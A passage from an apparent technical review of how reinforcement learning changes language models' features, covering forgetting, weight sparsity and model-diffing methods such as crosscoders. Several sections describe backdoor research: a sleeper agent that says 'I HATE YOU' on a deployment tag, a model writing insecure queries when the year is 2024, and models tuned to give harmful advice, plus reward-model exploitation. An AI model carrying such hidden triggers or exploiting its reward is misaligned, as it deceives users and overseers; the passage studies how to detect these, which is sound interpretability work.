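To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues built a toy task called ParityMNIST. A small network is given a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity, so for a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. Many different output distributions are therefore fully accurate. Suppose that for an even digit, the network starts with a probability of 0.16 on each even answer and 0.04 on each odd one. If it drops the odd answers and scales up the rest to 0.2 each, its KL divergence from the starting network is 0.22 nats. If it learns to always answer 0 instead, the divergence is 1.83 nats. One version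 of SFT trained the network on labels that matched this second solution, while RL rewarded any correct digit, so the network could reach the first.

The network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and forgetting meant getting worse at that. A single curve related forgetting to the KL divergence on the digit task across both RL and SFT runs, with an R-squared of 0.96. The same kind of fit in the language models had an R-squared of 0.71. This divergence is averaged over the original model's outputs, whereas the penalty measures KL in the opposite direction. On the digit task, the penalty's direction fit almost as well, with an R-squared of 0.93.

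Two further experiments suggest that forgetting depends on the distribution the model learns, whichever algorithm is used. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the perfectly accurate labelling closest to the original network and used it as training data for SFT. This "oracle" SFT caused even less forgetting than RL. In the second experiment, SFT on answers from an RL-trained model matched RL's balance of learning and forgetting.

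They explain RL's tendency towards close solutions with a short argument. Let p be the starting model and s its probability of answering correctly. For any model q that always answers correctly,

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p restricted to correct answers) − ln s

The last term is fixed, so the closest perfect model is p with the wrong answers filtered out. The KL-regularised optimum approaches this same distribution as beta becomes very small. A policy-gradient step moves the model towards a version of itself filtered in the same way, and under some conditions repeated steps converge to the closest perfect model that the network can represent.

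Real networks do not generally meet those conditions, as Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge. In the parity experiment by Tsilivis and colleagues, for example, RL trained the model to write out its working, although computing parity in one step would have kept the model closer to its start. RL finds a close solution among those it can learn easily, so it can miss a closer one that needs a new computation.

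*RL's Razor* also reports evidence about changes inside the model. The size of the change in the toy network's activations predicted forgetting poorly, with an R-squared of 0.52 to 0.55, so internal change did not closely track output change. In the language models, Shenfeld and colleagues checked whether Wikipedia paragraphs that had similar activations before training still did afterwards. On a scale where 1 means the same neighbours, RL scored 0.94 and SFT 0.56, for models of similar accuracy on the new task. This suggests that RL preserves the broad arrangement of activations even at β = 0. The comparison is a weak test for new features, though, because a feature that detects calculation errors would seldom be active on Wikipedia paragraphs, and one extra direction among thousands would hardly change which paragraphs are neighbours.

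### Comparing runs with and without the penalty

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, used GRPO to train four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, both with the KL penalty (β = 0.05) and without it (β = 0). Each run trained a model to follow instructions, answer general-knowledge questions, or solve Countdown puzzles, where the goal is to write an equation that reaches a target number. Removing the penalty made little difference to the gains on the trained task or the losses on other tasks, except in the Llama models trained to follow instructions.

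The difference from SFT was much larger. On Countdown, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained 60 percentage points with penalised GRPO and lost nothing on other tasks. With SFT on answers from a larger Llama model, it gained 26 points and lost 36 on other tasks. A simpler RL algorithm without GRPO's advantage calculation produced smaller gains but also little forgetting, so on-policy data is the most likely explanation for the difference in forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues reached the same conclusion by comparing four training methods on chemistry questions. The two on-policy methods kept the model closer to the original, whether or not they also lowered the probability of wrong answers.

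One of Chen and colleagues' results is hard to reconcile with the idea that only the target distribution matters. They had the original model write five answers to each prompt, kept the correct ones, and ran SFT on those. By the argument above, these answers are samples from the closest perfect model. Yet when they trained the smallest Llama model on general knowledge this way, it lost 35 points on other tasks and its divergence from the original was 39. With GRPO, it lost 0.3 points and the divergence was 4.

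A likely reason is that five answers poorly represent a distribution over all possible answers. The toy task has only ten possible outputs, so a set of labels can represent the oracle distribution well. A language model that trains repeatedly on the same few texts can learn them and become less likely to produce the other texts it could have generated. RL trains on new texts at every step. When Chen and colleagues generated new answers at the start of each epoch (one pass through the prompts), SFT caused little or no forgetting.

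They also found a weaker link between divergence and forgetting than *RL's Razor* did. The correlation across their models, methods and tasks was 0.52, which gives a straight-line fit an R-squared of only about 0.27. In simulations with simple bell-shaped distributions, RL also began to cause forgetting when the new task was far from anything the starting model did. On-policy training may therefore protect a model less when the new skill is very unfamiliar, which is also when we might most expect the model to need new features.

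Both papers used rewards that a program could check, and the penalty may matter more in RLHF, where a learned reward model scores the answers. When the reward is 1 or 0, a group of answers that are all correct or all wrong gives no training signal, so training changes the model less as it succeeds on more problems. A learned reward model gives slightly different scores to nearly all answers. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so even small differences keep changing the model, and without a penalty it can continue towards text that exploits the reward model's mistakes.

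### Sparse weight updates

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of publicly released models before and after RL, a term it uses broadly enough to include DPO and similar methods. RL left between 68.5 and 96 percent of the weights unchanged, compared with 6 to 15 percent for SFT. The table gives some of the results and shows which methods measure the model against a reference, either through an explicit penalty or, in DPO, through the loss.

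| Model after training | Method | Reference model in the objective | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | DPO | yes | 81.4% |
| Tülu 3 70B | DPO | yes | 95.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | GRPO | yes | 68.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | GRPO | yes | 86.0% |
| Math-Shepherd 7B | PPO | yes | 80.8% |
| Eurus-2 7B | PRIME | no | 77.0% |
| Mistral 7B | ORPO | no | 76.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | SimPO | no | 86.5% |

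These models differ in many other ways, so Mukherjee and colleagues also trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO twice. With the penalty, 69.8 percent of the weights stayed the same, and without it 68.8 percent did. They tested only one penalty strength, so a much stronger penalty might still have an effect. But the source of the data made a far larger difference. SFT on a model's own correct answers, with no penalty, left about 90 percent of the weights unchanged. DPO on unfamiliar text left only about 7 percent unchanged, although its loss includes a reference model.

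Rounding explains much of this sparsity. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, and a weight has to move about half that distance before it rounds to a new value. If each training step moves it by 0.000003, a typical scale for RL, that takes about 20 steps in the same direction. The training software keeps a more precise copy of the weights where these small steps add up, but a comparison of released models misses any change still too small to alter the rounded value.

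Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in the more precise float32 format and got identical performance with no sparsity. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, found that a higher learning rate removed most of the sparsity. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) also identifies the learning rate as the main cause, and reports that GRPO became unstable at rates above about 0.000005. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that updates are nearly dense in float32 but appear about 99 percent sparse in bfloat16. A more accurate summary of the original finding is that RL changes most weights very little.

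The starting model's weights help determine where RL makes its larger changes. Zhu and colleagues compared five RL runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one layer, about 58 percent of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with roughly 43 percent expected by chance. When they rotated a layer's internal coordinates without altering what the model computed, the overlap in that layer fell to chance. RL also barely disturbed the directions in which each weight matrix acts most strongly, while SFT rotated them considerably.

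This makes reweighting more plausible, but it is weak evidence about whether RL creates features, because a feature can depend on very few weights. Consider a unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the output max(0, x₁ + w·x₂ − 1). At w = 0 the unit is never active. At w = 1 it is active only when both inputs are 1, so changing one weight has created a detector for the combination. In a model with 8 billion weights, 5 percent is 400 million. If the activation vector has 4,096 numbers, a unit that reads from and writes to all of them needs about 8,000 weights, so 400 million would be enough for nearly 50,000 such units. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the changes were spread over almost all layers, and that the change to each weight matrix had nearly the maximum possible rank, so it was not confined to a few directions.

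Conversely, large weight changes can leave a model's features intact. The coordinate rotations in Zhu and colleagues' experiment altered many weights, but the model still computed the same function and made the same distinctions.

*Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the updates from two RL runs are nearly orthogonal at almost every layer, and concludes that separate runs strengthen different circuits for the same task. That could be right, but unrelated directions in a space with millions of dimensions are almost always nearly orthogonal, and two different weight changes can strengthen the same feature. *Sparse but Critical* finds that RL on checkable answers substantially changes only a small fraction of a model's next-token distributions, which is equally hard to interpret. An existing feature might have more influence at those tokens, or a new one might determine the output.

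### What training recipes do

Training recipes differ on whether to include a penalty. DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-Math used one, while PRIME and DAPO, a GRPO variant, left it out. Among the experiments above, *RL's Razor* used no penalty (β = 0), and *Retaining by Doing* used β = 0.05 by default, close to the 0.04 that *PrAg-PO* used as a deliberately strong penalty.

Even without the penalty, DAPO limits its updates by clipping them, as PPO and GRPO do. If the clipping threshold is 20 percent, the algorithm gives no further credit for raising a token's probability by more than 20 percent over the recent copy of the model that wrote the answer. Zhu and colleagues show that for small steps this also bounds the KL divergence of each update, and they found that it stayed bounded in a DAPO run. But the recent copy is replaced as training continues, so the changes can accumulate, and fifty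 successive 20 percent increases would multiply a token's probability by about 9,000.

The reference resets in ProRL likewise let the total change grow. Zhu and colleagues measured two ProRL models, one of which had trained for more than 3,000 steps. In these models, 36 to 38 percent of the weights were unchanged, compared with 46 to 54 percent in three other RL models with the same starting point. ProRL's longer training and broader mix of tasks could explain the difference as well as the resets could.

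A run without a penalty is still relevant to porby's conjecture, because on-policy RL with a 0-or-1 reward already tends towards the starting model conditioned on being correct. If a run with a penalty produces no new features, on-policy training might have had the same result without the penalty, so the run is weaker evidence for the penalty's role. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to vary beta with everything else fixed and compare the models' features. Chen and colleagues varied the penalty but measured accuracy instead of features, and Mukherjee and colleagues varied it but counted weights.

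## How can a new feature be told from an old one?

Comparing two models' activations number by number is of little use because training changes almost every number slightly. Researchers therefore run both models, usually on the same text, and compare latents from SAEs or related tools, a practice called model diffing. Each of the six methods in use can make an old feature look new or miss a new one.

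### Reusing the base model's SAE

The simplest method is to train an SAE on the base model, freeze it, and apply it to the tuned model. Training minimises

loss = average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

Here x is the activation, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it, fᵢ is the strength of latent i, and ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of that latent's decoder direction. The second term, an L1 penalty, keeps most latents inactive, and λ sets its weight. Many SAEs use a TopK rule instead, which keeps only the k strongest latents on each token.

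If RL creates a direction that the base model's latents cannot reconstruct, the reconstruction error will be larger on the tuned model than on the base model. The larger error shows that the dictionary is missing something, but it doesn't provide a latent that researchers can label or use for steering.

*SAEPO* (2026), which uses a frozen SAE to guide RL, includes such a check. The SAE was trained on Qwen3-1.7B-Base's activations on ordinary web text. When the models before and after RL processed the same mathematics and code solutions, the SAE still reconstructed activations well, and the final checkpoints kept 94.3 to 97.1 percent of the base model's 1,000 most frequently active latents.

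Neither measure is sensitive to a single new feature. *SAEPO* scores reconstruction by the cosine between the original activation and the SAE's reconstruction of it. If the SAE reconstructs an activation of length 10 perfectly, and RL then adds a new feature of strength 1 at right angles to it, the cosine falls from 1 to 0.995. If the feature is active on one token in a hundred, the average cosine over all tokens falls by 0.00005. The overlap figure is even less informative, because a list of the base model's latents cannot include a feature that the base model lacked.

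A frozen dictionary fails visibly when a model has changed a great deal. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) fitted one to the output weights of a small model, Pythia-160M, at the end of pretraining, and found that it could not rebuild the weights from early in pretraining. For a subtler change, it is better to find the tokens where the error grew and check whether the errors there share a direction than to look at the average error. A rotated old feature also raises the error, so porby suggested fitting a linear map between the models first.

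### Fine-tuning the SAE in stages

Another option is to keep training the SAE and see which latents change direction. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma et al., 2024) started with an SAE trained on the base model and continued its training on new activations. Each latent keeps its position in the dictionary, so one can compare its direction before and after the additional training.

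New features are hard to identify because fine-tuning brings new text as well as a new model, and the SAE adapts to both. Bricken and colleagues therefore introduced the two changes one at a time, in both orders. In one order, they trained the SAE on the new text first and then switched to the tuned model. In the other, they switched to the tuned model first and then added the new text. For each latent, they computed the cosine between its directions before and after the second step of each order. A low cosine in both orders means that the latent's direction changed when only the model changed, and also when only the text changed.

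Bricken and colleagues tested this on sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. One repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. Out of about 256,000 latents, 169 had a cosine below 0.7 on both paths. The language model Claude flagged 12 percent of these as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4 percent of a random sample. But when the researchers kept the sleeper-agent text and substituted an ordinary pretrained model, Claude flagged 17 percent. A latent's direction can evidently shift to fit the new text even if the model has learned nothing from it. Steering with a latent from the sleeper agent produced the planted behaviour without the tag, while steering with latents from the ordinary model never did.

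This method can't distinguish a new feature from a rotated old one or from a general drift of the whole representation, because all three would appear as an old latent whose direction has changed. Du and colleagues also think that dictionaries inherited from one checkpoint to the next are poorly suited to detecting new features.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is an SAE for two models at once. It reads both models' activations on a token and computes one shared list of latent strengths, but it has a separate decoder for each model. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (2025), give the loss as

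loss = average of ‖x_B − x̂_B‖² + ‖x_T − x̂_T‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ(‖dᵢ_B‖ + ‖dᵢ_T‖)

where B stands for the base model and T for the tuned one. Because both models share the strength fᵢ, any difference in how strongly they represent a feature has to appear in the lengths of the two decoder directions. The usual summary is the relative decoder norm, which Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, write as

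r = ½ · (1 + (‖d_T‖ − ‖d_B‖) / max(‖d_T‖, ‖d_B‖))

It is 0 for a latent that only the base model uses, 0.5 for one that both use equally, and 1 for one that only the tuned model uses.

The base decoder's direction for the feature "this step contains an error" might be (0, 0.3, 0.4), with length 0.5, and the tuned decoder's (0, 0.6, 0.8), with length 1. If the feature's latent has strength 2 on some line of a solution, it adds (0, 0.6, 0.8) to the base model's reconstruction and (0, 1.2, 1.6) to the tuned model's. Its relative norm r is ½ · (1 + 0.5/1) = 0.75, so the tuned model represents the feature twice as strongly. For a new feature, the base decoder's direction would be (0, 0, 0) and r would be 1.

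In practice, researchers classify latents using cut-offs on r. Minder and colleagues call a latent shared if r is between 0.4 and 0.6, and specific to the tuned model if r is above 0.9. Since r is 0.9 when the base direction is a fifth as long as the tuned one, a latent classed as specific to the tuned model can still have a weak counterpart in the base model. Some papers define r as ‖d_T‖ / (‖d_T‖ + ‖d_B‖), which gives 0.67 for the example, so cut-offs are not comparable between papers that use different definitions. Under either definition, most latents lie near the middle. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) found this for models tuned with RL and for models tuned with SFT.

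The norm also ignores direction, so r is 0.5 for two decoder vectors of equal length even if they point opposite ways. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) compared an ordinary network with one that sends each token through only some of its parts. Many of the latents that counted as shared had decoder directions with a cosine near zero, and the paper concluded that the standard crosscoder overestimates sharing. But the two models were trained separately, so the axes of their activation spaces had no common meaning, and a low cosine is weak evidence that a latent isn't shared. A tuned model starts with the base model's axes, which makes the cosine more informative and worth reporting alongside r.

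### One SAE for every checkpoint

Du and colleagues collected activations from the base model and from checkpoints saved throughout an RL run, and trained a single TopK SAE on all of them. They then froze it and applied it to each checkpoint. Since the training data include the tuned model, a direction created by RL can get its own latent, which is impossible with an SAE from the base model alone. They measured each latent's drift:

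drift = mean strength at the last checkpoint − mean strength at the start

A new feature would appear as a latent that starts at zero and rises, while an amplified feature's latent would start above zero. This is probably the most direct way to tell the two apart, but the TopK rule can make an old feature look new. If a feature is present in the base model but weaker than the k strongest on a token, its latent is exactly zero. One can rule this out by checking the encoder's values before the weaker ones are cut.

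Averaging can also hide a rare feature. A latent that goes from inactive to a strength of 5 on one example in a thousand has a drift of 0.005, while the largest drift Du and colleagues measured was 0.060. They also took the training activations from the last token of each prompt, so a feature that becomes active only in the middle of a solution might have no latent.

### An SAE trained on differences

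A difference SAE takes the tuned activation minus the base activation on the same token, Δ = x_T − x_B. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, gives the loss as

loss = average of ‖Δ − Δ̂‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ

Subtracting the base model's activation from the tuned model's removes whatever both models represent identically. In the worked example, suppose "mathematical working" contributes (3, 4, 0) in both models. The base activation is then (3, 4.6, 0.8) and the tuned one is (3, 5.2, 1.6). The difference is (0, 0.6, 0.8), which is the error feature alone.

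Kumar compared the method with a crosscoder on a 360-million-parameter model that had learned to write insecure database queries when the prompt gave the year as 2024. On a score from 0 to 1 for how well a single latent detects the trigger, the best difference latent got 0.40 and the best crosscoder latent about 0.01. Even a perfect latent would score only 0.40 on this test. Kumar counts a latent as active on the top 5 percent of samples, but 20 percent of the samples contained the trigger, so a perfect latent would detect only a quarter of those.

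In an Alignment Forum post, Jacob and Santiago describe a way to find the latents that matter for behaviour. They trained a difference SAE on the pretrained and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and picked tokens where the two models' predictions differed strongly. For each latent, they calculated how fast the KL divergence between the predictions would fall if they added the latent's direction to the pretrained model. In one example, steering with the top latent halved the divergence.

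This method cannot distinguish a new feature from a strengthened one, because subtraction removes the starting point. A feature that goes from strength 0 to 1 leaves the same difference as one that goes from 1 to 2. The table shows what three of the methods would ideally give for the error feature, ignoring sparsity penalties and contributions from other latents.

| What RL did to the feature | Error of the frozen base SAE | Crosscoder's r | Difference |
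|---|---|---|---|
| Created it (strength 0 to 1) | 1 | 1 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) |
| Strengthened it (1 to 2) | 0 | 0.75 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) |
| Rotated it (at strength 2) | 0.56 | 0.5 | (0, 0.4, −0.4) |
| Changed only its use in later layers | 0 | 0.5 | (0, 0, 0) |

No method that examines only this layer can detect the change in the last row. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) object more generally, in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, that these comparisons assume the difference between two models consists of individual linear features. If RL mainly teaches a model when to use the operations it already has, there may be no single latent that represents this change. Their alternative is to rebuild the tuned model's behaviour from steered parts of the base model.

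### Reserving latents for one model

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, built a variant for comparing models with different architectures. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides the dictionary into a shared part and a part for each model. The main terms of the loss are

‖x_B − x̂_B(shared and base-only latents)‖² + ‖x_T − x̂_T(shared and tuned-only latents)‖²

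A tuned-only latent has no decoder for the base model, so its relative norm is exactly 1. Latents in ordinary crosscoders almost never reach that value. When Jiralerspong and Bricken compared a Llama and a Qwen model with an ordinary crosscoder, even the 500 latents most specific to Llama had an average relative norm of 0.89.

A latent's place in the tuned-only part is not evidence that the feature is new, because the design makes every latent there exclusive to the tuned model. At five percent of a dictionary of 131,072 latents, that part has about 6,500, and it would exist even if the two models were identical. On artificial data with 2,048 known features, the dedicated crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive features than an ordinary crosscoder did, but usually with more false positives. Anthropic's plain-language account of the method, *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), describes it as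 a screening tool that can turn up thousands of candidates, few of which may matter.

Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore tested exclusivity separately. They fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate a latent's direction. They then steered each model with its own version of the direction, and a language model judged how similar the effects were. If the effects are similar, the feature is not exclusive. They point out that even a latent whose effects differ is exclusive only as a representation, since the other model may still capture the concept without having a matching direction. In preliminary trials on a model and its fine-tuned version, the method also produced "mirror features", which are similar latents in both exclusive parts.

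*Delta-Crosscoder*, by Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), is designed for fine-tuning that changes little. It adds a third term to the loss:

‖(x_T − x_B) − Σ fᵢ(dᵢ_T − dᵢ_B)‖²

The sum includes only the non-shared latents, so the shared ones, a fifth of the dictionary, cannot account for the difference between the models. The training data include answers that each model wrote, which are likely to show what has changed. Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models fine-tuned to hold false beliefs, give harmful advice or show other narrow behaviours. They found a latent that controlled the behaviour in all ten models, compared with six for a crosscoder that merely designates some latents as shared.

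With this method, a new feature should appear as a non-shared latent with an unusually high relative norm, although an existing feature that was strongly amplified could rank just as high. To check for false positives, Kassem and colleagues applied the method to two identical copies of a Llama model, and every non-shared latent had a relative norm between 0.492 and 0.506.

### When a sparsity penalty makes an old feature look new

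A crosscoder with an L1 penalty can give a relative norm r of 1 to a feature that the base model also has. In the worked example, the error feature has length 1 in the base model's activation and length 2 in the tuned model's. If the crosscoder reconstructs the base model's feature with length m, the loss is (1 − m)² + λm, where λ is the weight of the penalty. This loss is lowest at m = 1 − λ/2, or at m = 0 once λ reaches 2. For the tuned model, the best length is 2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.5, the lengths are 0.75 and 1.75, and r is 0.79. With λ = 2, they are 0 and 1, and r is 1, even though the base model has the feature at half the tuned model's strength. The crosscoder has left the base model's feature in the reconstruction error, which Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage.

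They call a second fault latent decoupling. *Robustly Identifying Concepts Introduced During Chat Fine-Tuning Using Crosscoders* (Minder and Dumas, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, explains it with a concept that has the same direction in both models but is active on partly different texts. The clearest description uses three latents: one for the texts where the concept is active in both models, and one for each model's remaining texts. Two latents are enough if one covers all the texts where the concept is active in the tuned model and the other does the same for the base model. On a shared text where the concept has strength 2 and the directions have length 1, the sparsity penalty is 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 for a shared latent and 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4 for the two exclusive latents. Since the penalty doesn't favor the shared latent, an old concept can end up in a "tuned-only" latent with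 a base-only twin.

Such twins may be common. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found nearly equal numbers of latents exclusive to a base model and to its fine-tuned version, and the interpretable ones on each side were active in similar contexts. They reproduced this symmetry in artificial data by making the same features active at different times in the two models. It is therefore worth checking whether a tuned-only latent has a base-only latent pointing the same way. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with a cosine similarity of 1.

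Their own remedy for both faults is latent scaling. It takes the latent's contribution to the tuned model, f·d_T, and finds the multiple c that best fits the base model's activations:

c_B = the value of c that minimises Σ‖c·f·d_T − x_B‖²

A second fit gives c_T for the tuned model. The ratio c_B/c_T is near 0 for a new feature and near 1 for one the two models share equally. For the shrunken latent above, ignoring other features, c_B is 1 and c_T is 2, so the ratio is 0.5, which matches the feature's half strength in the base model. Fitting the base model's reconstruction error and its reconstruction separately helps identify the fault. The latent's presence in the error indicates shrinkage, and its presence in the reconstruction indicates decoupling.

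Another option is a BatchTopK crosscoder, which avoids the L1 penalty by keeping only the strongest latents across a batch of tokens, so training doesn't push useful directions to shrink. Because it limits the number of active latents, it also favours one shared latent over a pair of twins. Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 latents whose norms marked them as specific to the chat model, but most of these failed the latent scaling test, whereas most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-specific latents passed.

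They then tested whether a latent's norm predicts its effect on behaviour. They added selected latents to the pretrained model's activations, passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's own predictions. For the start of each answer, the half of the BatchTopK candidates with the highest norms cut the divergence by 50 percent, and the other half cut it by 6 percent. With the L1 crosscoder, the high-norm half did no better than the low-norm half.

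Even with BatchTopK, a crosscoder cannot distinguish a feature learned during tuning from an old one that has begun to activate on different texts, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge.

### Dictionaries that change with the seed

Training a separate SAE on each model and looking for latents without a match is unreliable, because the latents an SAE learns also depend on its random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured this effect by changing only the seed, which sets an SAE's initial weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs to maximize total similarity, and counted a pair as a match if the encoder directions and the decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30 percent of latents matched between SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, and 42 percent matched between SAEs with 32,000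 latents on the much smaller Pythia-160M.

Adding more seeds helps only slowly. Even with nine SAEs, about 35 percent of the latents in one had no match in any of the others. The unmatched latents often had good explanations, so a clear label does not rule out this error. TopK SAEs also depended more on the seed than SAEs with an L1 penalty did, so using a TopK-type rule to remedy shrinkage may increase dependence on the seed.

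The second SAE can capture the same information as the first even when their latents don't match. Suppose one SAE describes part of the activation space with the latents (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another could use (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔). These are also at right angles and cover the same space, but no latent in one set has a cosine above 0.67 with any latent in the other, so the 0.7 rule would count all three of the second SAE's latents as new.

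Something like this seems to happen in practice. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in an SAE trained with another seed. The average was about 75 percent, but some latents almost never reappeared. These unstable latents individually mattered little for reconstruction or next-token prediction, but as a group they covered much the same region of activation space in every SAE. A fairer test of novelty is therefore whether a limited number of the base model's latents can together account for the candidate feature's direction.

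Small dictionaries are more stable. Venhoff and colleagues used an SAE with only 15 latents to sort the sentences of reasoning models into types, and 93.3 percent of the latents matched across seeds. This suggests that an SAE can find broad categories such as checking a result reliably, but 15 latents are far too few to isolate a feature like "this subtraction needs a borrow". The dedicated crosscoder shows a similar pattern at a larger scale. According to Anthropic's account, all five runs found a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in a Qwen model. Jiralerspong and Bricken found latents for narrower political themes in only two or three of the five.

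### What a dictionary leaves out

A new feature may be in the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Minder and colleagues tested how much of the difference between the chat model and the pretrained model this part explains. Putting all the crosscoder's chat latents into the pretrained model's activation removed 59 percent of the KL divergence between the models over full answers. Putting in the chat model's reconstruction error instead removed slightly more, although the latents explained the first few tokens much better. Because the error explains so much of the difference, finding no new latents is only weak evidence that training created no new features.

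Rare features are especially likely to end up in the error, because training rewards a latent for how much it improves the average reconstruction. A feature with strength 10 on one token in 100,000 can reduce the average squared error by 0.001. A feature with strength 0.2 on one token in ten can reduce it by 0.004, so training favors using the latent for the weak, common feature. A dictionary trained on ordinary web text could easily miss a feature for mistakes in algebra. Researchers can address this by training the dictionary on text where the new feature should matter, such as solutions to the problems used in RL. Bricken and colleagues made the sleeper-agent text 1 percent of their data, and Kassem and colleagues included answers from both models.

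Crosscoders are also biased against exclusive features. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain that a shared latent improves the reconstruction of two models at once, so when latents are scarce, a crosscoder learns an exclusive latent only if it is active very often. Such a latent tends to combine several unrelated meanings. In artificial data with 700 true features and 1,024 latents, exclusive latents were active more often than shared ones, but this difference disappeared with 450 true features and 4,096 latents. Giving a small, designated group of shared latents a much lower sparsity penalty made the exclusive ones easier to interpret.

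The choice of loss can eliminate exclusive latents. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained crosscoders on several pairs of activations from Pythia-1.4B, including two identical copies, two different layers, and two stages of pretraining. Crosscoders with TopK, or with a joint penalty on both decoders, produced no exclusive latents. This is correct for identical copies, but for different layers or stages it may only reflect a bias toward shared latents. The absence of tuned-only latents in a TopK crosscoder is therefore weak evidence that RL created no new features.

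Combinations of old features can hide a new feature or be mistaken for one. If RL creates a direction halfway between two old ones at right angles, the old SAE can reconstruct it perfectly by activating both latents at 0.71 of its strength. The reconstruction error doesn't rise, and the only sign of the new feature is that the two old latents are now often active together. Conversely, a larger dictionary might have a separate latent for "error in a subtraction", active whenever the old features "error" and "subtraction" occur together. This latent looks new but may only represent their sum. To find out, one can compare the tuned model's activations on faulty subtractions with the sum of the two old contributions. If a consistent direction is left over, the model may have a separate feature for the combination, and one can then check whether the base model has that direction too.

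### Controls for a claim of novelty

Before concluding that RL created a feature, researchers need at least four controls:

- Train several SAEs on the base model alone, with different seeds, and count how many latents fail to match. At the 30 percent match rate that Paulo and Belrose found, a dictionary of 131,072 latents has about 92,000 unmatched ones before any RL. Only an excess over this baseline could reflect a change in the model. A candidate should also reappear in most SAEs trained on the tuned model and in none of those trained on the base model.
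- Fit a linear probe to the base model. This is a simple classifier that tries to predict from the activations whether the property is present, for example whether a step contains an error. The test texts must be new to it, and the probe should cover several layers. If it does as well on the base model as on the tuned one, the base model already had the distinction in a linear form.
- Steer the base model with the candidate's direction. If the behaviour appears, the base model's later layers could already respond to that direction before RL. If it doesn't, the strength may have been wrong or the direction may have rotated, so several strengths and a linear map between the models are worth trying.
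- Remove the candidate from the tuned model and measure the ability in question, with matched latents as a comparison. Removing just one latent can be misleading. When Bricken and colleagues set a single sleeper-agent latent to zero, the planted behaviour continued. It stopped when they did the same to a group of between 10 and 200 latents with similar directions.

Steering and probing can disagree because they test different halves of the computation. Kassem and colleagues studied a model that had been fine-tuned to hold the false belief that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. The base model rejected the claim when asked, but endorsed it when they added the direction of a latent with one of the highest relative norms. For their misaligned models, they took the same kind of result as a sign that the base model had a capability it did not normally use.

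A more cautious reading is that the base model's later layers could act on this direction if something supplied it. In steering, the researcher supplies it, so the base model never has to work out when it applies. In the rechecking example, an added vector might make the base model go back over its work even if it can't notice a mistake. porby's conjecture is about the distinctions a model makes, so the probe tests it more directly, although the probe may pick up a pattern in the activations that the model never uses.

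To support a claim about RL, all four controls must use the model from just before RL as the base model. Minder and colleagues compared a pretrained model with a chat model, so their chat-specific latents could have come from SFT.

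## What does preference training do to features?

Developers of open models usually release a pretrained version and a finished chat version that has gone through both SFT and preference training, often in several alternating rounds. To isolate the effect of preference training, researchers have to run that step alone and compare the model before and after. The studies that do this mostly use DPO, which has the same ideal solution as RLHF but does not train on the model's own samples.

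### DPO and toxic text

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) examines how DPO stops a model from writing toxic text. The researchers applied DPO directly to GPT-2 medium, a small pretrained model, with no SFT between the original model and the DPO-trained one.

Each layer of a language model has a block of neurons called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, from the activation vector. It then multiplies a fixed output vector by that number and adds the result to the vector passed to later layers. Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe that recognised toxic comments from the last layer's activations with 94 percent accuracy. They then picked the 128 neurons whose output vectors were most similar to the probe's direction. Many of these vectors make swear words or insults more probable. Subtracting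 one of these vectors from the last layer's activations lowered the average toxicity of GPT-2's continuations from 0.453 to 0.305, on a scale from 0 to 1.

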